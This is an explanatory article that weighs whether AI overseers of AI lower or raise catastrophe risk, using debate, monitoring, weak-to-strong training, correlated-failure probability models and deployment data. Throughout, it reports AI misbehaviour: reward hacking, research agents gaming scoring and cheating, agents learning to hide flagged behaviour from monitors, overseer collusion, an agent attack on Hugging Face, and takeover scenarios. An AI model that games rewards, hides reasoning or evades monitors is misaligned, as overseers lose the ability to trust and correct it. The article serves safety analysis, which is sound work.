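# Using AI to oversee AI: does it raise or lower the probability of catastrophe?

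## What it means for AI to oversee AI, and what the comparison is

AI oversight of AI is the use of one AI system (the overseer) to judge, monitor, test or train another (the overseen system). AI companies already do this at several points in the life of a product, largely because AI systems produce more work, and more complicated work, than people have time to read. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where a person could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's intentions or was safe to run. Research on "scalable oversight" looks for methods that let people, usually with AI help, supervise systems whose work they could not judge alone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should use substantially fewer resources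 than the work would otherwise require.

Researchers disagree about whether using AI to oversee AI raises or lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some expect it to lower the probability, since AI overseers can check work that no person will look at. Others expect that overseers built like the systems they watch will fail when those systems do, and that companies that trust such overseers will take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

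### Four jobs of an overseer

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little direction. The agent submits thousands of changes to the company's software each week, and a second model reads them. Nearly all the changes are harmless, but a dangerous one might copy the company's passwords to an outside server or switch off the logs that would record the copying.

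Oversight can begin before the agent is in use, with the second model supplying the training signal. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the agent attempt many tasks, scores each attempt and adjusts the agent towards whatever scored well. If the second model gives the scores, its errors become part of what the agent learns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this, known as reward hacking, on mathematics problems. When a model was trained against a weaker AI judge, its rewards rose while its answers got worse. A coding agent trained the same way might learn to write changes that the second model scores as careful, whether or not they are.

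Once the agent is at work, the second model monitors it, reading its actions or reasoning and flagging what looks harmful. At OpenAI, a model reviews each internal coding agent session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A monitor that reads an action before it takes effect can block the theft of a password, while one that reads it afterwards can only help the company respond. To limit costs, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, propose a cheap monitor for everything and a more capable, more expensive one for unclear cases.

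Testing comes between training and use. The second model tries to provoke bad behaviour. For example, it might leave a password file open in a practice project and see what the agent does with it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an automated search for the categories of user request that reliably make a model depart from its intended character. Shah and colleagues also want tests of the safeguards themselves, in which a team trains or prompts a model to attempt a stand-in for real harm and records how often it succeeds. If testing misses a flaw, every copy of the agent will have it, whereas a monitor's miss affects only one change.

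The last job is safety research, where the second model designs training meant to make the next coding agent less likely to steal passwords. This was speculative until 2026, when Anthropic gave its Claude Sonnet 5 model an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and asked Sonnet 5 to fix the early model's faults. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and it did not check whether the gains would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

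### How the main methods work

*Debate* sets two AI systems against each other in front of a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in this one line of argument, without surveying every destination. Irving and colleagues also drew an analogy, which they offered only as an analogy, to complexity theory, where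 a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can check answers to problems in the class NP unaided, and with two perfect debaters can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. The proposal rests on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they left to experiment. One known difficulty, described by Shah and colleagues, is the obfuscated argument, in which a debater splits a claim into many parts, one of them false, and neither side knows which. In the coding company, one copy of the agent would defend a change and another would point to the line that copies the passwords, so the judge, either a person or a weaker model, would have only that line to examine.

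*AI feedback under written principles* replaces most human ratings with a short list of rules. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which has two stages. In the first, a model answers requests designed to draw out harmful replies, then repeatedly criticises its answer against a principle drawn at random from the list and rewrites it. The developers then train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system chooses the better of each pair under one of the principles. The choices are used to train a preference model, a program that scores any answer, and the score becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues used about ten principles where developers had typically gathered tens of thousands of human labels, although they kept human labels for helpfulness and used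 the AI's choices only for harmlessness. They hoped that AI could supervise AI more widely, provided that the supervisor's ability keeps up with that of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with what people intended. They also warned that the method automates decisions and may hide them.

*Weak-to-strong training* asks how much a strong model can learn from a teacher less able than itself. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples (with mistakes), and trained a much larger model on those labels. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

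PGR = (strong model taught by weak − weak teacher) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the pupil 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. The pupil can beat its teacher because it may already have the relevant knowledge and need only a cue to use it. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that favoured confident predictions. Results were poor for reward modelling (predicting which answers people prefer), which is the task closest to oversight. AI has since been used to find better weak-to-strong methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 0.97 on a pair of small models, where two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. The best of the copies'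 methods brought no statistically significant gain on a production model, and some of the copies tried to game the scoring.

*Monitoring of written reasoning* depends on current models writing out intermediate steps before they act. A monitor that reads those steps can detect a plan that the action alone would not reveal. For example, a change that opens a network connection looks routine in most software, but the model may have written in its reasoning that the connection is for sending passwords out. According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor reads both reasoning and tool use. In the research on alignment failures, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of its AI researchers at work, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. The company was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tended to appear in its reasoning, but said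 that future models might be different. Developers could cause that change by accident. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers penalise an agent in training whenever the monitor flags its behaviour, the agent may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Miss rate, correlated failure and catastrophe

The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous acts that an overseer fails to flag. If the coding agent makes 50 dangerous changes and the second model lets 5 of them through, the miss rate is 10%. This rate is hard to measure outside an experiment because nobody has a full list of the dangerous acts. Anthropic's 39 transcripts, for example, are only the ones the monitor found, so we can't tell from them how many it missed. Lowering the miss rate can also create more work for the people the overseer was meant to relieve. An overseer that flagged every change would miss nothing,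 but people would have to review every change themselves.

*Correlated failure* means that overseers fail on the same occasions more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two independent overseers that each miss 10% of dangerous changes would both miss only 1%, but two copies of one model might well both miss close to 10%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so only agreement beyond that level suggests correlation. The overseen system may also share the overseer's weakness. If the coding agent and the second model learned from similar data, the second model may approve an insecure change for the same reason that the agent wrote it. Collusion is a separate problem, in which the overseer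 recognises the danger and does not report it. It requires a misaligned overseer, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

*Catastrophe* here means harm on a very large scale from AI systems that people can no longer control. Authors set different thresholds for it, and their estimates are comparable only if their thresholds are. Shah and colleagues use the term "severe harm", which certainly includes the permanent destruction of humanity. They place the threshold somewhere above a fatal self-driving car crash and leave the exact point to society. A stolen password is not a catastrophe under any of these definitions, though it could be a step towards one. The difference between smaller harms and catastrophe affects which situations the argument for a method covers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might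 argue that a debate-trained system is safe, assumes a low-stakes setting and treats high stakes as an extension.

### Three comparisons

Whether AI oversight raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on the alternative, which might be the same deployment with no oversight, the same deployment with only human oversight, or less deployment. The coding company example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of alternative matters. Suppose that the agent attempts 100 dangerous changes a year at full deployment and that the second model misses 20% of them. The company's engineers have time to read 10% of all changes, picked at random, and they miss 10% of the dangerous changes they read.

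| Arrangement | Dangerous changes attempted | Dangerous changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment, AI overseer | 100 | 20 |
| Full deployment, no oversight | 100 | 100 |
| Full deployment, human oversight only | 100 | 91 |
| One tenth of the deployment, human oversight only | 10 | 1 |

Compared with no oversight, the second model removes four fifths of the danger. Almost any monitor looks good on this comparison, unless it makes the agent worse, which could happen if the company also trained the agent on the monitor's verdicts. Good oversight in training may prevent dangerous acts as well as catch them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that, in more powerful systems, small exploits grow into scheming, where a system performs well in training to gain power later. To the extent that this is true, better oversight makes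 scheming less likely and so lowers *exposure*, the number of dangerous acts attempted in a period.

How AI oversight compares with human-only oversight depends on workload. At full deployment the engineers barely make a difference, because they never see nine tenths of the changes. If the company were small enough for them to read everything, 10 dangerous changes would get through, and replacing the engineers with the second model would double that number. Adding the model while the engineers keep reading should help, provided they don't start deferring to it; Shah and colleagues list such over-reliance among the risks of AI assistance. It is also unclear whether humans or AI are better overseers per item read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges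 from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges were still much more accurate than the people, but the people were not experts and about half began with a false belief about the topic, so the experiment is better evidence about what debate adds than about whether to use human or AI overseers.

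The result reverses if the alternative was less deployment. If the company would otherwise have limited the agent to a tenth of the work because it couldn't check the rest, adding the second model raises the number of dangerous changes that get through from 1 to 20. The second model would need a miss rate below 1% to let fewer through than the engineers did, because the agent now does ten times as much work and the engineers reviewed its smaller output carefully. This comparison is right only if the overseer is the reason for the extra deployment. A company under pressure from competitors might have deployed the agent everywhere with no monitor, in which case the 20 should be compared with the 100 in the table. Shah and colleagues also note that restraint by one developer may accomplish little if a less cautious one races ahead.

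## The argument that widespread deployment makes AI the main overseer

The case for relying on AI overseers usually starts from how much work AI systems do. In numbered form it runs:

1. AI systems become numerous.
2. They act faster, in greater volume and with more skill than people can check.
3. Only AI can check at that scale.
4. Control of AI therefore rests mainly on AI.

Apollo Research made this argument briefly in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), a commercial announcement of a monitor for coding agents. The company wrote that human attention becomes the bottleneck once an organisation moves from one experimental agent to a fleet of hundreds.

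People who accept this conclusion may have different claims in mind. AI oversight is *necessary* if some dangerous acts would get past every other safeguard. It is the *main* safeguard if removing it would raise the risk more than removing any other. It is *sufficient* if the risk would be acceptable with nothing else in place. Suppose the coding agent attempts 100 dangerous changes a year. Rules on what the agent can reach stop 90 of them, and an AI monitor misses 20% of the changes that reach it, so two get through. Without the monitor 10 would, and without the access rules 20 would. In this invented case AI oversight is necessary for getting below 10, but the access rules are the main safeguard, and the monitor alone lets through ten times as many changes as the two together. Volume alone can at most show that AI oversight is necessary. Calling it the main safeguard also requires evidence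 that the others are weak, and calling it sufficient requires evidence that AI overseers seldom miss the same thing.

### How much AI systems do, and how much people read

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed public count. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A separate system read transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person.

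Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the later system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If so, the agents produced roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people looked at about one in every one or two million. Someone who spent ten seconds on each decision and worked 160 hours a month would get through 57,600, so reviewing a billion decisions in a month would take over 17,000 full-time readers. That is technically possible, but it would be very expensive, ten seconds is too short to catch anything subtle, and agents that had to wait for a reader before each action would lose much of their speed.

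These figures cover only Anthropic, which reported them itself and is probably among the most automated companies in the world. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Other releases point the same way. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that total use is rising rapidly. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, users and their tools recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. However, the number of changes is weak evidence of how many needed a careful reader.

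He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give a better picture of what happens to human review in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They measured output in pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for review, using records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, they compared the change in each developer's monthly output after taking up AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold and that the rest of the increase came from company-wide trends.

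Review did not grow to match:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more code than before. For every 100 pull requests the company had before the change, it later had 310. People looked at 89 of the first 100 and about 210 of the later 310, so the number that nobody looked at rose from 11 to about 99. Reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

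The company seems to have suffered no obvious harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The measures are even less informative about catastrophe, because a company reverses a change only when someone notices the problem, so an agent that had hidden a way to steal passwords would not affect the reversal rate.

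It is also debatable whether this company was unable to review the code or chose not to. Its spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and some of that money could have paid for reviewers' time. He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable site for AI, so most firms have probably moved less far.

### Whether only AI can do the checking

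If volume is the only obstacle to human review, people can read a random sample. This works well for common faults. If one AI change in ten were insecure, a few hundred careful readings would reveal it. Sampling is much less useful for rare dangers, because when a reader finds nothing wrong in *n* randomly chosen items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After a thousand clean transcripts, as many as 3 in every 1,000 could still be harmful, which is up to 150,000 a week if there are 50 million transcripts a week. Catching individual rare acts requires checking nearly everything, and at this volume some kind of machine has to do it.

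If reviewers lacked the skill to check AI systems' work, the problem would be worse, because reading more carefully would not help. The evidence for such a skill gap is weaker than the evidence on volume. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models rerun the code behind published papers to see whether the results hold. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. The evaluation group METR, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But doing a task and checking one are different abilities, and work that took 16 hours may take ten minutes or a month to verify. As far as anyone can tell, the reviewers who approved code without comment were mostly short of time.

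The three investigators who looked into the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had to go through 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, said the volume made it impossible to understand events without AI, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* But AI help was not sufficient. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the AI analysts repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence.

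Academic peer review has run into the same problem. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers, since one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He proposes that reviewers stop reviewing the prose. When people can't keep up with the reading, they can sometimes change what has to be read. A software company, for example, could require each change to pass a fixed set of tests. This would reduce the reading but not eliminate it, because tests cover only the faults their writers thought of.

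Experience suggests that AI peer reviewers raise valid points that human reviewers don't, but also miss some that humans raise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% said the reviews had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms, so an editor who replaced the human panel with AI would lose roughly half of its criticisms.

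Nobody has good data on whether oversight is keeping up in AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the effects that existing evidence, mostly tests of ability, doesn't capture, and proposes ways to measure it.

### Karnofsky's checks and balances

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that having many AI systems could help with oversight as well as adding to the work. He worried that AI systems might become good at choosing actions whose problems people fail to notice, and suggested using some systems to supervise and criticise others, which he called "AI checks and balances". He thought the right arrangement of several systems might be safe even if no single one were.

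Computer security is his simplest example. A system with unintended aims might discover a software flaw and keep it secret until it became useful. Developers could train other systems purely to find and patch such flaws, and reward them more for reporting one than for almost anything else. If several of these systems compete, and each must find something the others missed to score even moderately well, then a system is unlikely to benefit from saving a flaw for later, because a rival will probably report it.

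Karnofsky would apply the same idea to audits. Training would reward the audited system for answers that people rate highly, and the auditor for convincing arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. He thought auditors might also be harder to deceive than people, since for the audited system it would be a little like deceiving a copy of itself. That similarity might equally give the auditor the same blind spots.

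Karnofsky gave two ways the arrangement could fail. The systems might collude, if a misaligned auditor could best serve its own aims by keeping quiet. Or the argument between two systems might become too hard for people to judge. He compared this to an eight-year-old who asks one adult to look for signs that another is lying, and then has to decide which one to believe. He suggested making collusion difficult by using systems that differ enough from each other, including some with deliberately limited abilities.

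His proposal relies heavily on incentives, but if training by trial and error can leave a system misaligned, as he thinks, it can do the same to the auditor. The auditor may report flaws throughout training because training rewards it for doing so, then behave differently once it has more to gain by staying silent. A more general doubt is that companies and governments already use audits, separate departments and review boards to get reliable results from unreliable people, and many of them still build dangerous technologies. Developers do have some advantages over employers, since they can copy an AI system, retrain it and test it thousands of times.

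In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a cautious company, Magma, that is close to building extremely powerful AI. If Magma could make its systems safe and deploy them throughout the economy, they could patch security holes before misaligned systems exploited them, and companies and governments could use Magma's tools to watch for dangerous acts. A misaligned system that tried to gain money or influence would have to compete with aligned ones. Karnofsky stresses that the safe systems and the people behind them must together be at least as powerful as the unsafe systems. He also calls this a moving target and says the approach mainly gains time. On his account, wide deployment helps when the systems are aligned. Deploying systems whose aims nobody has been able to verify might only increase exposure to risk.

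### Whether misaligned systems would keep one another in check

A bolder argument does not require the overseers to be aligned. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), while reviewing a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith's report assessed the argument that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070.

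Aschenbrenner described human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that competition keeps in check. His examples included China, which he called very misaligned and probably power-seeking, and Amazon, which society still manages to direct despite its great power and different aims. He expected a dangerous AI system to face the same pressures, because many other capable systems would already exist, some of them built for cyber-defence. He thought it would not be very hard to tell one system to fight another. He thought people would lose control only if many different systems failed in a correlated way and deceived everyone together from the start, despite plenty of chances for one of them to give the others away.

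Carlsmith replied in comments on the same document that Aschenbrenner's argument addressed a single system taking over the world, whereas his own concern was wider. He worried that without a competitive way to align AI, misaligned systems in general could become much more capable than people and the tools people control. He noted that chimpanzees have lost out to humans as a whole, even though humans constantly compete with one another and no single human has taken over the world. He also imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, which might hold one another in check indefinitely while people lost all influence over the result.

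He argued that misalignment would be correlated across systems because it depends on whether anyone has worked out how to align them. If nobody has, then everyone who builds such systems is building misaligned ones, however many companies are involved. He thought this could be dangerous even if the systems did not cooperate or coordinate to deceive people. A misaligned system will by assumption try to seize power in some situations, so getting it to fight another system as intended is close to the original problem of controlling it. The people relying on it would also want it to win, which gives them a reason to grant it more resources and freedom.

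Carlsmith then distinguished two ways people might remain competitive. The first was to build aligned systems that are as useful as misaligned ones, which he thought would be excellent but possibly too difficult. The second was to rely on other advantages, such as weaker AI tools, cybersecurity, control of computing power, or useful work from misaligned systems under tight restrictions. He called this second approach "a temporary fix if it works at all", at least while the most advanced systems kept improving, and guessed that he and Aschenbrenner mainly disagreed about how much it would achieve. But he agreed that early, less dangerous systems might help people find better ways of aligning later ones, and he took some comfort from the prospect of complicated bargaining between people and AI systems rather than a single AI bloc.

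The two men's analogies differ mostly in the capability gap they assume: humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees, but Amazon has no such advantage over the governments that regulate it. Aschenbrenner's case is fairly persuasive while the gap is small and the systems differ from one another. The number of agents alone adds little support, since 30,000 agents built on one company's models are not 30,000 independent checks. Both men were arguing from analogy in 2021, before anyone had run agents at this scale.

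### Safeguards that need no AI judgement

Some safeguards work at any scale without anyone having to judge each request. If the coding agent has no permission to open the password file, it can't open it, however many times it tries and whatever reason it gives. Krebs on Security (2026) describes careful isolation, which lets the operator control who and what can communicate with an agent, as a core tenet of securing agents. One reason for this is that outsiders can hide instructions in text that the agent reads.

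Simon Willison, a technology blogger, prefers detailed network logs and traditional analysis tools to AI monitors, and thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their networks too loosely, Inc. Russia reported in 2026. He warned that a malicious agent might try to fool a model it suspects is watching it. Inc. Russia also reported the view of Avery Pennarun, head of the networking company Tailscale, that little about this is new and that companies should control agents' access on the same principles as ordinary users'. Tailscale partnered with Apollo Research to launch Apollo's AI monitor, so he evidently thinks access controls and AI monitors are compatible.

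These safeguards matter for the wider question because they do not share the weaknesses of AI overseers. An AI overseer might approve an insecure connection because it learned from the same data as the agent, but a network rule that blocks all unknown servers does not have this problem. However, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is needed for the rest. For example, an access rule could stop the coding agent from sending passwords out of the company, but not from adding password-stealing code to a product that later runs on customers' machines.

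Restricting agents also makes them less useful. Srikumar and Nguyen report that, of the tools agents use, the share that directly edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A company that gives an agent such tools has decided not to isolate it completely. As agents write more of a company's software, they may end up writing the access rules as well.

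Logs have a different limitation, since somebody has to read them. Fixed alerts can pick out known patterns, such as a large transfer at night. In *Agentic Monitoring*, Congdon (2026) expects companies to use AI for anything less obvious, and quotes a team at Anthropic that assigned a copy of Claude to each component of a software system to read its logs and look for anything strange. The engineers kept their traditional alerts but found them "one-dimensional by comparison". That team was looking for software faults, rather than for an agent trying to hide its actions. Willison's worry about deception applies less to a log that the agent cannot alter, but an AI reading the log could still misjudge what it finds.

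Aschenbrenner argued that governments could also take the blunter option of stopping a rogue system physically, by intercepting shipments of chips or destroying data centres. Carlsmith answered that training takes far more computing power than running a finished system, so a dangerous system might need only a small share of the world's supply. He added that governments might not know where the system was or agree that they should act.

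### Cost, and the option of deploying less

Even where AI monitoring would help, companies may not pay for enough of it. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Storing every step of every agent's work soon becomes impractical, and the records may be spread over several firms. Someone must also deal with the alerts. Cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of analysts report burnout.

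The usual reply to the complaint about computing cost is the layered monitoring that Shah and colleagues propose, in which an expensive check examines only what a cheap one flags. Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check a model's output for violations of the company's policies, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. Layering cut that to about 1%. This largely answers the complaint, but it makes the cheap check more important, because anything it misses never reaches the better one. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes uses most heavily, and say that the level of monitoring now tends to depend on engineering budgets instead.

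The most basic objection is that the argument treats growth in the number of AI systems as inevitable, when people have a say in it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an executive set the target. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The argument may also be partly circular, since a company that believes AI can do the checking has less reason to limit how many agents it runs.

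Karnofsky's answer is "inaction risk", the chance that a less careful rival goes ahead anyway and the world faces the danger without Magma's defences. Its weight depends on whether companies and governments can restrain one another, and in September 2026 they were divided. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Whatever its rivals do, a single company can still keep agents out of its most dangerous work and have people read the little that remains.

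## Probability models of overseers that can fail together

A company that does not trust one AI overseer can add more. How much safety this adds depends mostly on how often the overseers miss the same dangerous act. Simple probability models express this relationship exactly, and they can also include the possibility that companies deploy more AI because they trust the overseers.

### From one overseer to many

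If each of n overseers misses a dangerous act with probability p, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is p^n. With p = 0.1, three overseers would all miss one dangerous act in 1,000, and six would all miss one in a million. If the overseers instead fail on exactly the same acts, they all miss one in 10, however many there are. A company with six overseers could not tell which case it was in by testing each overseer separately.

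Reliability engineers had the same problem with backup equipment. A power station may install three pumps where one would do, but a single flood can stop all three. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for this, which engineers call the *beta-factor model*. It splits the failures of each component into two parts. A fraction β, the common-cause share, comes from a cause that makes all the components fail at once, and the rest are independent. For overseers, this gives:

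joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the chance that the common cause makes every overseer fail, and the second is the chance that every overseer fails for its own separate reason. The exact formula differs slightly, because an overseer that has failed for the common reason can't also fail for a separate one. With p = 0.1, three overseers and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.000729, so the joint miss rate is about 0.0107. That is more than ten times the 0.001 expected if the overseers failed independently, even though only one failure in ten has a common cause.

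The table gives the joint miss rate for other cases, always with p = 0.1.

| Number of overseers | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.06% | 5.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.54% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.00% | 2.50% | 5.00% | 10% |

Adding overseers shrinks only the second term, so it can't push the joint miss rate below βp. At β = 0.1, going from three overseers to ten lowers the rate from 1.07% to 1.00%. Halving β to 0.05 with three overseers lowers it to 0.59%.

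The company could also improve each overseer, for example with training that halves the individual miss rate to 5%. If the training removes common and separate failures in equal proportion, the joint miss rate also roughly halves. If it removes only separate failures, the joint miss rate falls only from 1.07% to 1.01%, because all the common failures remain. They now make up a fifth of each overseer's misses. A company that tracked only individual miss rates would wrongly think its oversight had become twice as good.

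Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor and the system it audits may share a model family, training data, tools, guardrails or a hosting service. Each shared component has some probability of making both fail on the same fault. The chance that at least one of these common causes strikes is

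γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)(1 − γ₃)…

with one bracket for each shared component. This γ plays the same part as βp above: no number of auditors built from the audited system's components can bring the share of faults that escape below it. A single auditor that shares nothing with the system may do better. If the system and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and fail independently, only 1% of faults escape both, whereas a large panel at β = 0.5 would let through at least 5%. The panel could still win if β were very low. At β = 0.05 its minimum would be 0.5%.

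Ghanem and Al-Bander also consider a company that audits its own agent using an internal team, a second agent from the same model family, and logs from the provider. If β is 0.9 and the team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds, the audit reveals 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assumed both values rather than measuring them, so the result illustrates how quickly the losses multiply and doesn't estimate how real audits perform.

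### Weighing overseers against exposure

To compare AI oversight with more cautious deployment, the model needs two more quantities: exposure, E, and the chance that a missed act leads to catastrophe, c. As long as the total is small,

risk of catastrophe ≈ E × joint miss rate × c

The following numbers are invented. With only human overseers, a company deploys its agents cautiously. The agents attempt one dangerous act, and the humans have a 50% chance of missing it. With three AI overseers, the company deploys its agents far more widely, and they attempt 20 dangerous acts. Each AI overseer misses 10% of dangerous acts. Under either arrangement, each missed act has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

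| Oversight | Dangerous acts | Joint miss rate | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 1 | 50% | 0.50% |
| Three AI overseers, β = 0 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Three AI overseers, β = 0.1 | 20 | 1.07% | 0.21% |
| Three AI overseers, β = 0.25 | 20 | 2.54% | 0.51% |
| Three AI overseers, β = 0.5 | 20 | 5.01% | 1.00% |
| Three AI overseers, β = 1 | 20 | 10% | 2.00% |

AI oversight cuts the risk by more than half at β = 0.1 and doubles it at β = 0.5, with the break-even point near β = 0.25. Only β differs between these rows, so two people who agree on how good each overseer is and how much more the company would deploy could still disagree about whether the overseers reduce the risk.

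The value of c multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it affects the size of the risk but not which option is riskier. Using AI overseers raises the risk if exposure grows by a larger factor than the miss rate shrinks. In this example, they lower the risk as long as the number of dangerous acts stays below 0.5 divided by their joint miss rate. That limit is 500 acts if they fail independently, about 47 at β = 0.1, about 10 at β = 0.5 and 5 if they always fail together. At β = 0.1, adding even an unlimited number of overseers would raise the limit only from about 47 to 50. These limits matter only if the overseers are the reason for the extra deployment.

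Real values of β for AI overseers are uncertain. Errors among the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4 to 0.5 if each judge is wrong no more than a third of the time. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which implies a β of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Both sets of judges were grading text, not looking for dangerous acts. Where evidence is missing, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for groups of AI validators, cautiously treats validators from one model family as highly or completely correlated. If the correlation were complete, the AI overseers in the example would carry a 2% risk, four times the human figure.

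### Assumptions that could change the answer
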